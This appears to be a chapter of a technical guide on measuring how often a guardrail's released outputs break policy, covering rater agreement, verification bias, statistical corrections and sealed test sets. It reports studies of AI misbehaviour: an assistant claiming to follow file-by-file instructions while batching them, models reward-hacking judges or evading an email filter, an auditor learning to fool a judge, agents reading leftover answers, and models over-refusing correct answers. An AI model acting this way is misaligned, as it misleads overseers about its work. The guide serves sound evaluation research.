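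A second rater exposes most of these mistakes. If the two raters' errors are unrelated, they will almost never wrongly flag the same output, so nearly every false alarm will show up as a disagreement. So will most violations that only one rater overlooks. Because so few released outputs are flagged, a third person can review every flagged output, including those both raters flagged. Both raters may still miss the same violation. Having the third person also read a random sample of the outputs that neither rater flagged gives some protection against this.

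This third step, *adjudication*, can involve more than counting votes. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of whether guardrails respect authorisation. For instance, a refund is allowed while an employee's delegated authority is active but forbidden after someone revokes it. Three people with experience in security and access control labelled 200 such cases using a shared guideline. They saw the same policy, request and evidence as the guardrails, but not each other's labels or any guardrail's prediction.

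All three agreed on 186 cases. They discussed the other 14, and in 3 of them the group decided that the one person who disagreed had been right and changed the majority label. Three labels in 200 is 1.5%, which hardly matters in a test where half the cases are forbidden. But in a sample of released outputs, where only one in 195 is a violation, an error of that size could exceed the violation rate the evaluator is trying to measure.

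Discussion is risky because the most senior or most confident person may prevail. For a simple slip, such as an overlooked address, a third rater who does not know how the first two voted is probably safer. When two raters have read the same clause differently, a panel that includes the policy's owner is more useful, because the problem is the wording and will come up again.

The raters' original labels are worth keeping because adjudication produces a single answer for each output, and the evaluator needs the original labels to calculate how often the raters agreed. A cluster of disagreements under one clause also suggests that the clause is unclear. If the policy's owner later settles what the clause means, the evaluator can use those disagreements to find the affected outputs without starting again.

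Dropping contested outputs to get a cleaner test set is likely to make the checker look better than it is, since outputs that divide careful readers tend to be difficult for software too. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) criticises this practice in datasets used to train and test language models, because it removes the cases in which values conflict.

### Measuring how far raters agree

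The share of outputs on which two raters agree says little when violations are rare. Two people who passed every released output without reading it would agree 100% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The table gives invented results for the sample of 600.

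| | Both flag | Only one flags | Neither flags | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 blocked drafts | 53 | 12 | 35 | 88.0% | 0.75 |
| 500 released outputs | 1 | 6 | 493 | 98.8% | 0.24 |
| All 600 | 54 | 18 | 528 | 97.0% | 0.84 |

Across the whole sample, one rater flagged 60 outputs (10%) and the other 66 (11%). If they had flagged at random at those rates, they would both have flagged 0.10 × 0.11 of the outputs and both passed 0.90 × 0.89. Chance agreement is therefore 81.2%, and kappa is (0.970 − 0.812) / (1 − 0.812) = 0.84.

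Kappa for the released outputs, in the middle row, is only 0.24. Each rater flagged four of these outputs, but they had only one in common, and their agreement of 98.8% is barely above the 98.4% expected by chance. The combined kappa is higher than the kappa for either group because the raters can easily tell a typical blocked draft from a typical released one. An evaluator should report the groups separately, since the remaining violation rate relies on the raters' agreement on released outputs. The 0.24 is also very uncertain. If the raters had flagged four outputs each with two in common, kappa would have been 0.50.

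*Fleiss' kappa* applies the same correction to three or more raters. It averages the share of rater pairs that agree on each output, and calculates chance agreement from how often the whole group used each label. In the test by Jing and colleagues, every pair agreed on the 186 unanimous cases and one pair in three agreed on each of the 14 others, so the average is 95.3%. About half the cases were lawful, so chance agreement is about 50%, and kappa is (0.953 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.91, the value the paper reports.

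A high kappa shows that the raters applied the same standard, but the standard may be wrong, so every label could be wrong even with a kappa of 1.00. Two raters who work from the checker's rule list will both miss violations that the list omits, just as the checker does. Raters can also agree on a wrong label because they lack a fact. In an example from Wu and Gong, an assistant shares a "Team Reference Sheet" with a new colleague. Raters will probably all approve this unless somebody tells them that only HR and management may read the sheet.

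A low kappa is a more reliable signal. If raters cannot agree, some of them must be mistaken or the policy must allow more than one reading. Either way, their labels are a poor standard for judging a checker until someone finds out why they disagree.

### When people are not the final authority

Evaluators often treat human judgement as final. This is reasonable for deciding what a policy means, because people wrote it and its owner can say what it was supposed to forbid. But a person reading an agent's account may have no way to tell whether the agent did what it claimed.

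Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, tested this with instructions about how to do a task. A user asks an AI assistant to open 50 files one at a time. The assistant agrees, processes them all with a single command, and reports that it has finished. The log of its tool calls shows what happened, but its written reply may look the same whether or not it followed the instruction.

Ten volunteers without specialist training judged 29 items from such sessions, sorting them into genuine, partial and false compliance. Nine saw only the text, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.130, which is slight agreement. The tenth also had information about the tools, and including that person lowers kappa to 0.074. The assistant had followed the instruction in 15 of the items, but the majority of the nine text-only raters identified none of them.

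Zero out of 15 is only slightly worse than guessing. If a majority means at least five of the nine votes, people choosing at random among three categories would have identified only about two of the 15. Six language models that read the same text were not reliable either. They were right 40% to 53% of the time on average and 60% at best, while calling every item compliant would have scored 52%. Automatic scoring of the tool-call logs matched the reference labels at least 95% of the time.

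Shin goes further and argues that no reader, human or machine, could detect the difference from text alone. The argument uses a theorem from information theory that processing a signal cannot add information the signal lacks. The argument holds for any part of the agent's behaviour that leaves no trace in its reply, and the proof assumes that such a part exists and is unrelated to the text. In practice, an agent's behaviour sometimes does leave traces in its reply. For example, a report that quotes an odd detail from each of 50 files is some evidence that the agent read them. The experiment is good evidence that untrained people can't reliably check an agent's procedure by reading its replies, and the remedy is to show them the log.

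Raters also need the relevant records for any other clause that depends on a fact outside the text. For example, they need the approval record to judge whether a purchase above EUR 5,000 was approved, and the recipient's status on the day an email was sent to judge whether that person was entitled to read it. If the record completely settles the question, a program can apply the clause and people can work on other cases. Both the records and the programs still need spot checks, since AgentDojo's automatic checks missed some successful attacks.

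People did much better in an audit by Bao and colleagues, where everything they needed was on the page. Language models wrote the test's 91 requests from the researchers' outlines, and the researchers screened them. Each request looks routine but contains a hidden difficulty. In one, a form asks for the "initial exhibition date" of a film that had a festival premiere, a cinema release, an online event and a streaming release. A good answer points out that the form does not define the term, or asks which date the term means. A language-model judge graded four models' responses as aware of the difficulty, partly aware or failed.

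Three researchers then labelled 50 of the responses without knowing which model had written them or how the judge had labelled them. The kappa between them was 0.95. The judge matched their majority label on 84.0% of the responses, with a kappa of 0.71. The gap was widest on the 14 requests that were missing information, like the one about the film. The researchers all agreed on these, but the judge matched them on only 10 (71.4%, kappa 0.55). It tended to reward answers that added a caveat but gave a date anyway.

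The judge made four errors in the 14 ambiguous cases and four in the other 36, a difference too small to prove that it is weaker on ambiguous requests. Bao and colleagues also treat the human kappa only as a sign that trained annotators can apply their grading scheme consistently. Still, good reference labels exposed four errors on ambiguous requests that shared a specific habit, which the developers could correct in the judge's instructions. That habit would have been hard to identify from the 84% total alone.

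The raters in the two studies differed in both their training and what they could see, so the gap between 0.130 and 0.95 does not isolate the effect of either. An evaluator has to consider both. Ordinary readers can recognise a disclosed email address or an insult, but they cannot reliably tell whether a laboratory protocol would help someone make a weapon or whether a program has a security hole, so the raters for those clauses should be specialists. Blair and Maron had the defence lawyers judge the documents for this reason, since a document counted as relevant only if the person who had asked for it found it useful. Specialists are expensive, so an evaluator can have generalists label the plain clauses and reserve the specialists for the rest. The specialists still need to see the relevant evidence, because a security expert who sees only an agent's reply has no better view of its tool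 calls than anyone else.

Even well-informed experts will be unable to judge some outputs, so raters need an "undecidable" label. Here the word means that the policy and the available evidence do not settle the case, which is a more ordinary problem than the mathematical undecidability discussed earlier. Without this label, raters have to guess, and their guesses are counted as firm verdicts. Raters should also record why they could not decide. If a record is missing, the evaluator can try to obtain it, and if a clause is ambiguous, its owner can rule on it.

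Jing and colleagues had two cases of the second kind. Their experts called both lawful, but both were unresolved under a stricter reading of who had to issue an approval. The researchers kept the experts' labels and also reported results without the two cases.

With a sample of released outputs, it is more informative to calculate the violation rate twice, counting undecidable outputs first as compliant and then as violations. If raters find 3 violations and 5 undecidable outputs among 500, the rate is 0.6% if all five are compliant and 1.6% if none are. An operator who has promised to stay below 1% cannot tell whether the sample supports that promise, and reading more outputs will not help until somebody resolves those five.

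## Estimating the remaining violation rate and reporting it

In the running example, the guardrail's log records 248 blocked drafts and 9,752 released outputs. Human labels on a random sample from each group are enough to estimate that group's violation rate, which the log leaves out. Suppose raters label 1,000 released outputs and find 5 violations, then label 200 blocked drafts and find 121.

### One estimate from start to finish

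| | Total | Labelled | Violations found | Share | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released outputs | 9,752 | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% | 49 |
| Blocked drafts | 248 | 200 | 121 | 60.5% | 150 |

The estimated remaining violation rate is 0.5%. The checker caught about 150 of an estimated 199 violations, so its recall is about 75%. The other 98 drafts it blocked were compliant, which is 1.0% of all compliant drafts.

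These estimates are very close to the true values, but the evaluator cannot know that. For 5 violations in 1,000 outputs, the exact Clopper-Pearson 95% interval runs from 0.16% to 1.16%. The Wilson interval used earlier would start at 0.21% and end at about the same place. By the Clopper-Pearson interval, users received between 16 and 113 violations, and if the 150 caught violations are taken as exact, recall is between 57% and 90%. An operator who has promised to stay below 1% has probably done so but cannot show it with this sample. If raters read 2,000 outputs and found 10 violations, the upper limit would fall to about 0.9%.

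Treating the 150 violations in the blocked group as exact does little harm. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) distinguishes sampling error from the bounds that follow from the labels alone. Raters left only 48 blocked drafts unread, so the blocked group must contain between 121 and 169 violations. With 49 missed violations, recall is between 71% and 78%. Such bounds are useless for released outputs, because all 8,752 unread ones could in principle be violations. The estimate for released outputs is informative only because the sample was random, and further labelling should go to that group.

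As a guardrail improves, measuring its remaining violation rate takes more labels. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that the number of labels needed for a fixed relative precision is inversely proportional to the failure rate. If only 0.05% of released outputs were violations, raters would have to read about 10,000 outputs to find five.

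### When flagged items get most of the labels

Calculating recall and specificity directly from the pooled 1,200 labels gives wrong figures, because the raters read four in five blocked drafts but only one in ten released outputs. The raters found 126 violations, and the checker had caught 121 of them, so recall would come out at 96%. Specificity, the share of compliant drafts that the checker passes, would come out at 93% instead of 99%.

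Medical researchers call this *verification bias*, which arises when a test's result affects who gets the reference standard. Reviewing only the blocked drafts is the extreme case.

The usual remedy is the Begg-Greenes correction, which scales up the labels within each group before combining them. The first table in this section already did this. With B blocked drafts and R released outputs, and with v_B and v_R as the shares of violations among the labelled ones:

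recall = B × v_B / (B × v_B + R × v_R)

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a made-up example of a cancer scan. Of 500 people, 100 have abnormal scans, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds 50 cancers. Of the 400 people with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds 5 cancers. The uncorrected recall is 50 / 55, or 91%, and the corrected recall is 57%.

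The correction removes the bias but leaves the result very sensitive to the number of misses found. In the guardrail example, each violation found among the 1,000 released outputs stands for almost ten:

| Violations found in 1,000 released outputs | Estimated recall |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 94% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 84% |
| 5 | 75% |
| 7 | 69% |

About one random sample in ten would contain two violations or fewer, and the evaluator would then report a recall of at least 88%. Cronin and Vickers describe a real study of a test for human papillomavirus that reported a corrected recall of 100%. The researchers had found no missed cases among the people they verified, and a single missed case would have lowered the figure to 70%. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, does not help because if the sample contains no misses, none of the resamples will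 either, and the interval will be far too narrow.

Begg-Greenes also assumes that, within each group, the choice of items to label does not depend on whether they are violations. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, relay the practical advice to verify a random share of the negatives. User complaints cannot replace this random sample. If users complain about 40 released outputs and raters confirm 20 as violations, treating those 40 as a random sample would imply that half of all released outputs break the policy.

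Complaints can still put an upper limit on recall, the share of violations that the guardrail stops. If the guardrail correctly stopped 150 violations and raters confirmed from complaints that 20 others got through, recall is at most 150 / 170, or 88%. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) derives this ceiling for content moderation, with the caveat that the count of correct removals has to include every route by which the platform removes violations. Leaving one out makes the ceiling too low.

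Blocked and released drafts also need the same standard of labelling. An operator might pay specialists to review the blocked drafts and have a cheap model screen the released ones. Pavlou and colleagues explain that using a better reference for positive results than for negative ones inflates both recall and specificity. The cheap model would miss some violations among the released drafts, and the evaluator would count them as correct passes.

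### Correcting a count for known errors

Raters cannot read a thousand outputs every day, but the checker's count arrives at no cost. If its error rates are known, an evaluator can work back from the count to the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published the correction for medical tests in 1978. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it from the same relation that gave the self-scored rate on drafts earlier:

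apparent rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

The checker, which has a recall of 75% and a specificity of 99%, blocked 2.48% of drafts. The formula gives 0.0148 / 0.74 = 2.00%, which is correct. If the checker blocks 3.96% of drafts the following month, the formula gives 4.00%, which is correct as long as the error rates have not changed.

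The checker's error rates may well change. In an earlier example, a new model wrote the usual 200 violations plus 200 of a kind that the checker always misses, and the checker blocked 2.46% of drafts. Correcting that figure gives 1.97%, about half the true violation rate of 4%. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found that the accuracy of one guard model, Qwen3Guard-8B, fell from 91.0% on prompts from public benchmarks to 33.8% on new ones. Error rates measured on the public prompts would have been a poor basis for correcting counts on the new ones.

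The estimate can also be very imprecise. Edwards and colleagues correct the results of a rapid HIV test that was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%). The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, which an earlier study had measured on only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. The corrected prevalence would have been 5.7% if that person had tested negative, and below zero if a second person had tested positive.

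A negative estimate means the apparent rate is lower than false alarms alone should produce. Some researchers replace it with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does when it corrects a language model's judgements about whether pairs of review comments are similar. This can be reasonable when the negative estimate comes from sampling noise, but it is dangerous for a guardrail. Suppose an operator rescans the released outputs, gets 0%, and applies the recall and specificity measured on drafts. The formula gives −0.01 / 0.74, or −1.35%. Replacing that with zero would produce a "corrected" violation rate of 0%.

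The mistake is using error rates from the wrong group. The checker flags none of the released outputs, whether they are violations or compliant, so its recall among them is 0 and its specificity is 1. The correct calculation is then (0 + 1 − 1) / (0 + 1 − 1), or zero divided by zero. Edwards and colleagues explain that the method fails whenever a test is equally likely to flag true cases and non-cases, because the apparent rate is then the same whatever the true rate is. Therefore, no correction can recover the remaining violation rate from a rescan by the guardrail's own checker.

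### Adding a second judge to a few human labels

A different judge can usefully count violations among released outputs if it played no part in releasing them. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Pinterest. Every day, the system estimates the share of views that went to content breaking a given policy. It uses risk scores from Pinterest's enforcement models to sample risky items more often, but never as labels. A language model labels the sampled items using a prompt reviewed by policy experts, and staff check its labels against human ones.

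When violations are rare, the judge's false alarms inflate the measured violation rate, as a single human rater's do. Pinterest's rule of thumb is to apply the Rogan-Gladen correction once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured violation rate.

In the running example, suppose a second judge reads all 9,752 released outputs, catches 40 of the 50 violations and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 137 outputs, or 1.40%, nearly three times the true rate. The evaluator can correct this with *prediction-powered inference*, a method named in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). It subtracts the judge's average error on a human-labelled sample:

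estimate = judge's rate on all outputs − (judge's rate on the sample − human rate on the sample)

If the judge flags 14 of the 1,000 labelled outputs and people flag 5, the estimate is 1.40% − (1.4% − 0.5%) = 0.5%. The method does not need separate figures for recall and specificity. It is unbiased however bad the judge is, as long as people labelled a random sample of the same outputs. If the guardrail's own checker were the judge, it would flag nothing, and the estimate would be 0 − (0 − 0.5%) = 0.5%, which is the human result.

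An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. The table gives approximate standard errors, in percentage points, for 1,000 human labels and two possible judges that each catch 80% of the remaining violations. PPI++ is a version of prediction-powered inference that gives the judge less weight when it tracks the human labels poorly.

| Method | Judge wrongly flags 1% | Judge wrongly flags 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
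| Human labels alone | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| PPI++ with the ideal weight | 0.20 | 0.14 |

Two of the three corrections are worse with the first judge than ignoring the judge would be. Prediction-powered inference with the second judge is about as precise as 2,500 human labels would be. Before paying for a second judge, an evaluator should therefore check whether its false-alarm rate is well below the violation rate being measured.

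Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) make a similar comparison for Rogan-Gladen in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They tested seven language-model judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers. Using human labels to calibrate the judge gave no more precise a result than using the same number of labels directly for any of the seven. Calibration did improve precision on an easier benchmark.

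The evaluator has to estimate the ideal weight for PPI++ from the same human labels used to calculate the violation rate. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that PPI++ can do worse than human labels alone when there are few labels or the judge tracks them weakly. With normally distributed data and 20 labels, the correlation between judge and people must exceed about 0.24 for PPI++ to do better. The paper also shows that using the same labels for the weight and the estimate tends to make the interval too narrow, and it recommends splitting the labels in two. Evaluating a guardrail needs particular care because a sample of 1,000 with five violations provides only five chances to see whether the judge catches one.

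Researchers disagree about which correction to prefer, mostly because they assume different situations. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan-Gladen in large samples when people label a random part of the outputs being measured. Lee and colleagues consider an evaluator who reuses old labels after the true rate has changed. If the remaining violation rate rises to 2% while the first judge's recall and specificity stay the same, the judge flags 2.58% of outputs. Prediction-powered inference with last month's labels subtracts their average error of 0.89 points and gives 1.69%, which is too low, while Rogan-Gladen gives the correct 2.00%. Prediction-powered inference is therefore the better choice when fresh random labels are available, and Rogan-Gladen is better with old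 labels, but only if the judge's error rates haven't changed.

### What the guardrail adds

The remaining violation rate can be low partly because the model refuses forbidden requests by itself, so a low rate does not show that the guardrail is responsible. Suppose that 600 of the 10,000 prompts ask for something forbidden, and that all 200 violations come from these. The model refuses the other 400 by itself, and the guardrail stops 150 of the violations. The whole system then handles 550 of the 600 requests safely (92%), compared with 400 (67%) without the guardrail. The vendor could truthfully quote 92%, although the guardrail contributed 25 percentage points of it.

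In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) separated refusals by a guardrail from refusals by the model behind it. Each guardrail they tested screened prompts and wrote a fixed refusal message, so they could count its blocks exactly. One guardrail's share of the refusals was 0%, 41% to 45%, or 99%, depending on what it was given to read. The 99% came from a test in which the guardrail read the plain request behind a disguised one, which it could not do in live use. In another comparison, one protected system refused all 100 harmful requests and a second refused 91 of 100. The guardrail produced 99 of the first system's refusals and none of the second's.

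Counting blocks is a good first check, but some blocks stop drafts that were harmless anyway. To measure the benefit, an evaluator can run the same prompts with and without the guardrail:

1. Choose a random sample of real prompts, and add harmful ones as a separate group if real violations are too rare.
2. Save the model's first draft for each prompt. Without the guardrail, this is what the user would receive.
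3. Run the complete guardrail on that draft, including any edits and retries, and save what the user would receive.
4. Have people, or a judge independent of the guardrail, label both versions without knowing which is which.
5. Compare the results prompt by prompt, and count useful answers lost as well as violations stopped.

Starting both versions from the same draft prevents the model's random variation from looking like an effect of the guardrail. The comparison then depends only on the prompts whose result changed. If 12 prompts changed from a violation to a compliant result and 2 changed the other way, the exact McNemar test gives a probability of about 1.3% that a split at least this uneven would occur by chance. For a guardrail that only blocks, the samples at the start of this section already provide the comparison. The guardrail reduced violations from about 199 to 49 and blocked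 98 compliant answers.

A report of the violation rate should also state how often the guardrail refused harmless requests. In one set of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the configuration with the best safety score refused between 74% and 100% of comparable harmless requests.

Testing the whole system is also important. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) combined seven safeguards around one model. The false-refusal rate predicted from each safeguard's separate results was 60%, but the assembled system's rate was 83%. The benefit also depended on the adversary. A guard classifier cut the success rate of one kind of automated attack from 74% to 3%, but let through 19% of a second kind. A report should therefore state whether the prompts came from ordinary users or from people trying to defeat the guardrail.

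If an automatic judge labels both versions, it needs separate calibration for each. Suppose the judge catches 80% of violations in unguarded drafts but only half of the 50 that got past the guardrail, because those are harder to recognise. An evaluator who assumes 80% recall will take the 25 it finds and estimate 31 violations instead of 50. The guardrail would then seem to have removed 84% of violations when it removed 75%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more severe case when comparing two models on biology questions, where the result corrected with one shared calibration favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

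The choice of harmful prompts can also exaggerate a guardrail's value. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, wrote 647 harmful requests in blunt, direct and indirect wording and sent each version to the language model Gemma-4-31B-IT eight times. The model answered 12 of the blunt requests at least once, and 340 of the indirect ones. Seven monitors, each set to flag 1% of ordinary harmless requests, also flagged fewer of the harmful requests as the wording softened. On the indirect versions, their catch rate was 1.1 to 6.4 times as high for requests the model refused as for those it answered. Llama Guard 3 had the highest ratio, catching 26% of the refused requests and 4% of the answered ones.

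Catching a request that the model would have refused adds little protection, so Karne recommends reporting recall on the requests that the model would answer. Karne's monitors read requests, and the main results come from one model and single English messages. An output checker avoids part of the problem, because a draft that refuses contains no violation to catch. The problem returns if an evaluator tests the checker on a ready-made collection of harmful texts that the operator's model would never write. It is better to measure recall on violations collected from the model's own output.

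### A model report

A useful report lets a reader recalculate the main figures and see what nobody checked. The report below uses the running example, with invented details for the versions, raters and undecidable outputs.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Main result | 0.5% of released text outputs broke the policy (95% interval 0.16% to 1.16%) |
| Versions | Policy 4.1 and checker 2.3, both unchanged throughout the period |
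| Denominators | 10,000 drafts from ordinary users in June: 248 blocked and 9,752 released, with no retries |
| Sample | Random draws of 1,000 released outputs (5 violations) and 200 blocked drafts (121 violations) |
| Who labelled | Two raters from outside the guardrail team, using the policy and relevant records without seeing the checker's verdicts; a third settled disagreements |
| Missed violations | About 49 delivered (16 to 113); recall 75% (57% to 90%, taking the number caught as exact) |
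| Wrongful blocks | About 98, or 1.0% of compliant drafts (0.8% to 1.2%) |
| Without the guardrail | About 2.0% of drafts broke the policy |
| Undecidable | 2 of the 1,000 released outputs; counting both as violations gives 0.7% (0.3% to 1.4%) |
| Unexamined | 8,752 released outputs and 48 blocked drafts; all arguments passed to tools, which the checker does not read |
| Automatic judge | None |
| Self-scored rate | 2.48% of drafts and 0% of released outputs, according to the guardrail's own checker; not a measure of compliance with the policy |

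If a second judge contributed to the main result, the report should also give that judge's uncorrected count, the correction used, and the number and source of the human labels. Fiedler recommends also reporting the judge's recall + specificity − 1, with an interval, because corrected estimates become unstable as this value approaches zero.

An operator who needs a single figure for customers should use the upper limit and say that probably no more than about 1.2% of released text outputs broke the policy. The best estimate is "99.5% compliant", but customers who see only that figure won't know that the violation rate could be more than twice what it implies.

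## Keeping the measurement independent after the checker is changed

Suppose the engineers add a pattern for "at" and "dot" to catch the three spelled-out email addresses that the checker missed in the planted test. In real drafts, the pattern catches 20 of the 50 violations that used to get through but misses addresses disguised in other ways. Recall on real drafts rises from 75% to 85%, which is a worthwhile improvement. But the checker now catches all 60 violations in the planted test, so that test cannot reveal the 30 that still get through in real drafts.

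The same thing happens when developers add failed cases to the checker's training data, train the language model on them, or try 20 versions of a prompt and keep the one with the best score. Wahi tuned a judge's prompt on 15 code directories until the judge matched the human labels 80% of the time. With the same prompt, the judge matched 51.9% of the labels on the full set of 54 directories. Some of that drop may come from the labels, since a model supplied them for the other 39 directories.

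### Retraining on failed tests

In 2023, Wang and colleagues measured the effect of retraining using their MTTM tests, which disguise toxic messages in ways that people can still read. They trained a classifier on abusive tweets, tested it, and randomly chose 300 disguised messages that it had missed. They added these to the original training data, labelled as toxic, and trained the classifier again. Before retraining, it missed between 12.0% and 81.4% of the disguised messages, depending on the disguise. Afterwards it missed between 0% and 5.9%, and its accuracy on ordinary tweets fell only from 91.5% to 91.2%.

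This is good evidence that a classifier can learn known disguises from a few hundred examples at little cost. It doesn't show how the classifier would handle a new kind of disguise, because the retest used the same generator and the same kinds of alterations. The added examples and retest messages were also all toxic, so a classifier that had learned to flag any garbled text would have done just as well, even though it would also block harmless messages with typing errors.

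HateCheck is a suite of 3,728 short messages that cover 29 kinds of hateful language and harmless language that resembles it, grouped into 11 classes. According to *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), HateCheck's creators suggested building training cases that resemble failed tests, but warned that this could introduce new biases. In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) tested new kinds of case directly by training classifiers on parts of the suite, each time leaving out one kind of message, one targeted group or one whole class.

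Accuracy improved on the kinds and groups left out of training. It fell slightly on the classes left out, though not by a statistically significant amount. Performance on ordinary tweets fell significantly. After training on the suite, one classifier's estimated probability that a hateful tweet was hateful fell from 98% to 0.2%.

How much worse the checker gets on ordinary text may depend on how developers retrain it. Wang and colleagues mixed their 300 cases into the original data, whereas Luz de Araujo and Roth trained on the tweets first and the suite afterwards, which makes a model more likely to lose what it learned from the tweets. Luz de Araujo and Roth's result also suggests holding back whole classes of violation for testing. If the engineers have seen some spelled-out addresses, addresses hidden in a file name are a better test than more spelled-out ones, which are fairly easy.

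### Training against an imperfect score

Developers can also use a checker's verdicts to train the language model. This puts more pressure on the checker's mistakes than regenerating a draft until one passes, because the model keeps what it learns from each success. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as a sum:

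score = true quality + bias + noise

Training can raise the score by improving the model's outputs or by teaching the model to produce more of whatever the judge overrates. For example, a model rewarded for passing a filter that detects email addresses may learn to withhold them, or to write them as "name at example dot com" so that the filter misses them.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a proxy's score can diverge from the judgment it is meant to predict. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" model in place of people and trained smaller proxy models on its preferences between pairs of responses. They then optimised a language model's responses against a proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by generating many responses and keeping the one the proxy scored highest. As optimisation continued,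 the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell.

When the proxy picks the best of many responses, the gold score follows a simple curve:

gold score = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far optimisation has moved the responses from the original model's, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = α / (2β). At twice that distance, it is back to its starting value, although the proxy score still shows improvement.

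Simple random noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall in the gold score. If noise and quality are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy score is real, so the gold score should keep rising. The proxy must have had other errors, such as overrating certain kinds of response that optimisation then found. Larger proxies and more training data gave better results. The main limitation is that the gold scorer was also a model, so the curve does not show when people would have noticed a decline.

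Later work found similar problems with language-model judges. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that judges of mathematics answers are easy to exploit when their verdicts serve as training rewards. The exploits were ordinary wrong solutions, so scanning the outputs for strange text would not have caught them. Wahi saw a more obvious case, in which an automatic optimiser found keywords that raised a judge's scores and began every answer with a boilerplate preamble full of them.

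Collecting more labels brings only slow improvement. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that optimisation could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

### A judge that was too strict

A shared judge's errors can also make a system look worse than it is. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to audit a flight-booking agent. The auditor posed as a customer and earned rewards for getting the agent to break any of 20 policies. Programs checked 16 of the policies, and a language-model judge helped check the other four. The judge's verdicts contributed to both the training reward and the first set of reported results. One of the four policies the judge helped check required the agent to get explicit confirmation before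 changing a booking.

The researchers had checked that the judge usually repeated its own verdicts, with over 90% agreement on 50 conversations. Two people then labelled 208 instances of the four policies and disagreed on one. The table compares the judge with their shared verdicts on the other 207.

| | People: violation | People: no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: violation | 38 | 121 |
| Judge: no violation | 4 | 44 |

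The judge flagged 77% of the instances, and people flagged 20%. Its recall was 90%, but only 24% of its flags were right, and none were right on the confirmation policy.

To see whether training had exploited these errors, Mishra and colleagues counted the judge's flags for the confirmation policy at successive stages of training. With one training method, GRPO, the count rose from 133 to 302. A program that checked for actual changes made without confirmation verified none of these flags. The agent hardly ever changed a booking, so it had almost nothing to confirm. The auditor had learned to produce conversations that the judge misread. With another method, DPO, the count did not escalate. DPO learns only from which attempts scored best and worst, while GRPO also responds to the size of the reward.

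The researchers then rescored every auditor using programs for all 20 policies. Their main measure was coverage, the share of policies that an auditor got the agent to break at least once. The best auditors' coverage fell from 60% to 55% because the confirmation policy no longer counted as broken, and the ranking of the methods did not change. False alarms about a policy don't affect coverage if there is also at least one real violation of it. Raw violation counts were far less stable. Judge-assisted scoring gave one GRPO auditor 1,176 violations per 100 conversations, while program-only scoring of closely related versions gave about 150.

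The correction is convincing for the confirmation policy, because a log can show whether a booking changed. It is less convincing for policies that depend on meaning, because the new programs may miss real violations. Both annotators also co-wrote the paper, so their near-perfect agreement may partly reflect a shared understanding of the policies.

The judge's strictness made the booking agent look worse but inflated the auditor's score, because the auditor's job was to find violations. An evaluator therefore needs to check whose score a shared checker's errors raise. Strictness can also change a model's behaviour. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that when a judge doubts a kind of correct answer, a model trained on its verdicts learns to refuse to give that answer, and using a panel of judges that share the doubt does not prevent this. In a guardrail, such training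 could lower the count of wrongful blocks, because the model would refuse harmless requests before the checker had anything to block.

### Sealing a test set

The simplest protection is to keep a working set and a sealed set of cases. Engineers can study the working set as much as they like. Someone outside the team holds the sealed set and runs each new version of the checker on it. If the engineers need to see a sealed case to fix a fault, they move it permanently to the working set, where they can still use it to detect regressions, and a new case replaces it in the sealed set.

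Dietz and colleagues similarly recommend that a trusted party keep a hidden set of test topics. The set has to stay hidden from the AI system as well as the staff. In some of Wahi's early tests, agents could read files left over from previous evaluations, including the answers.

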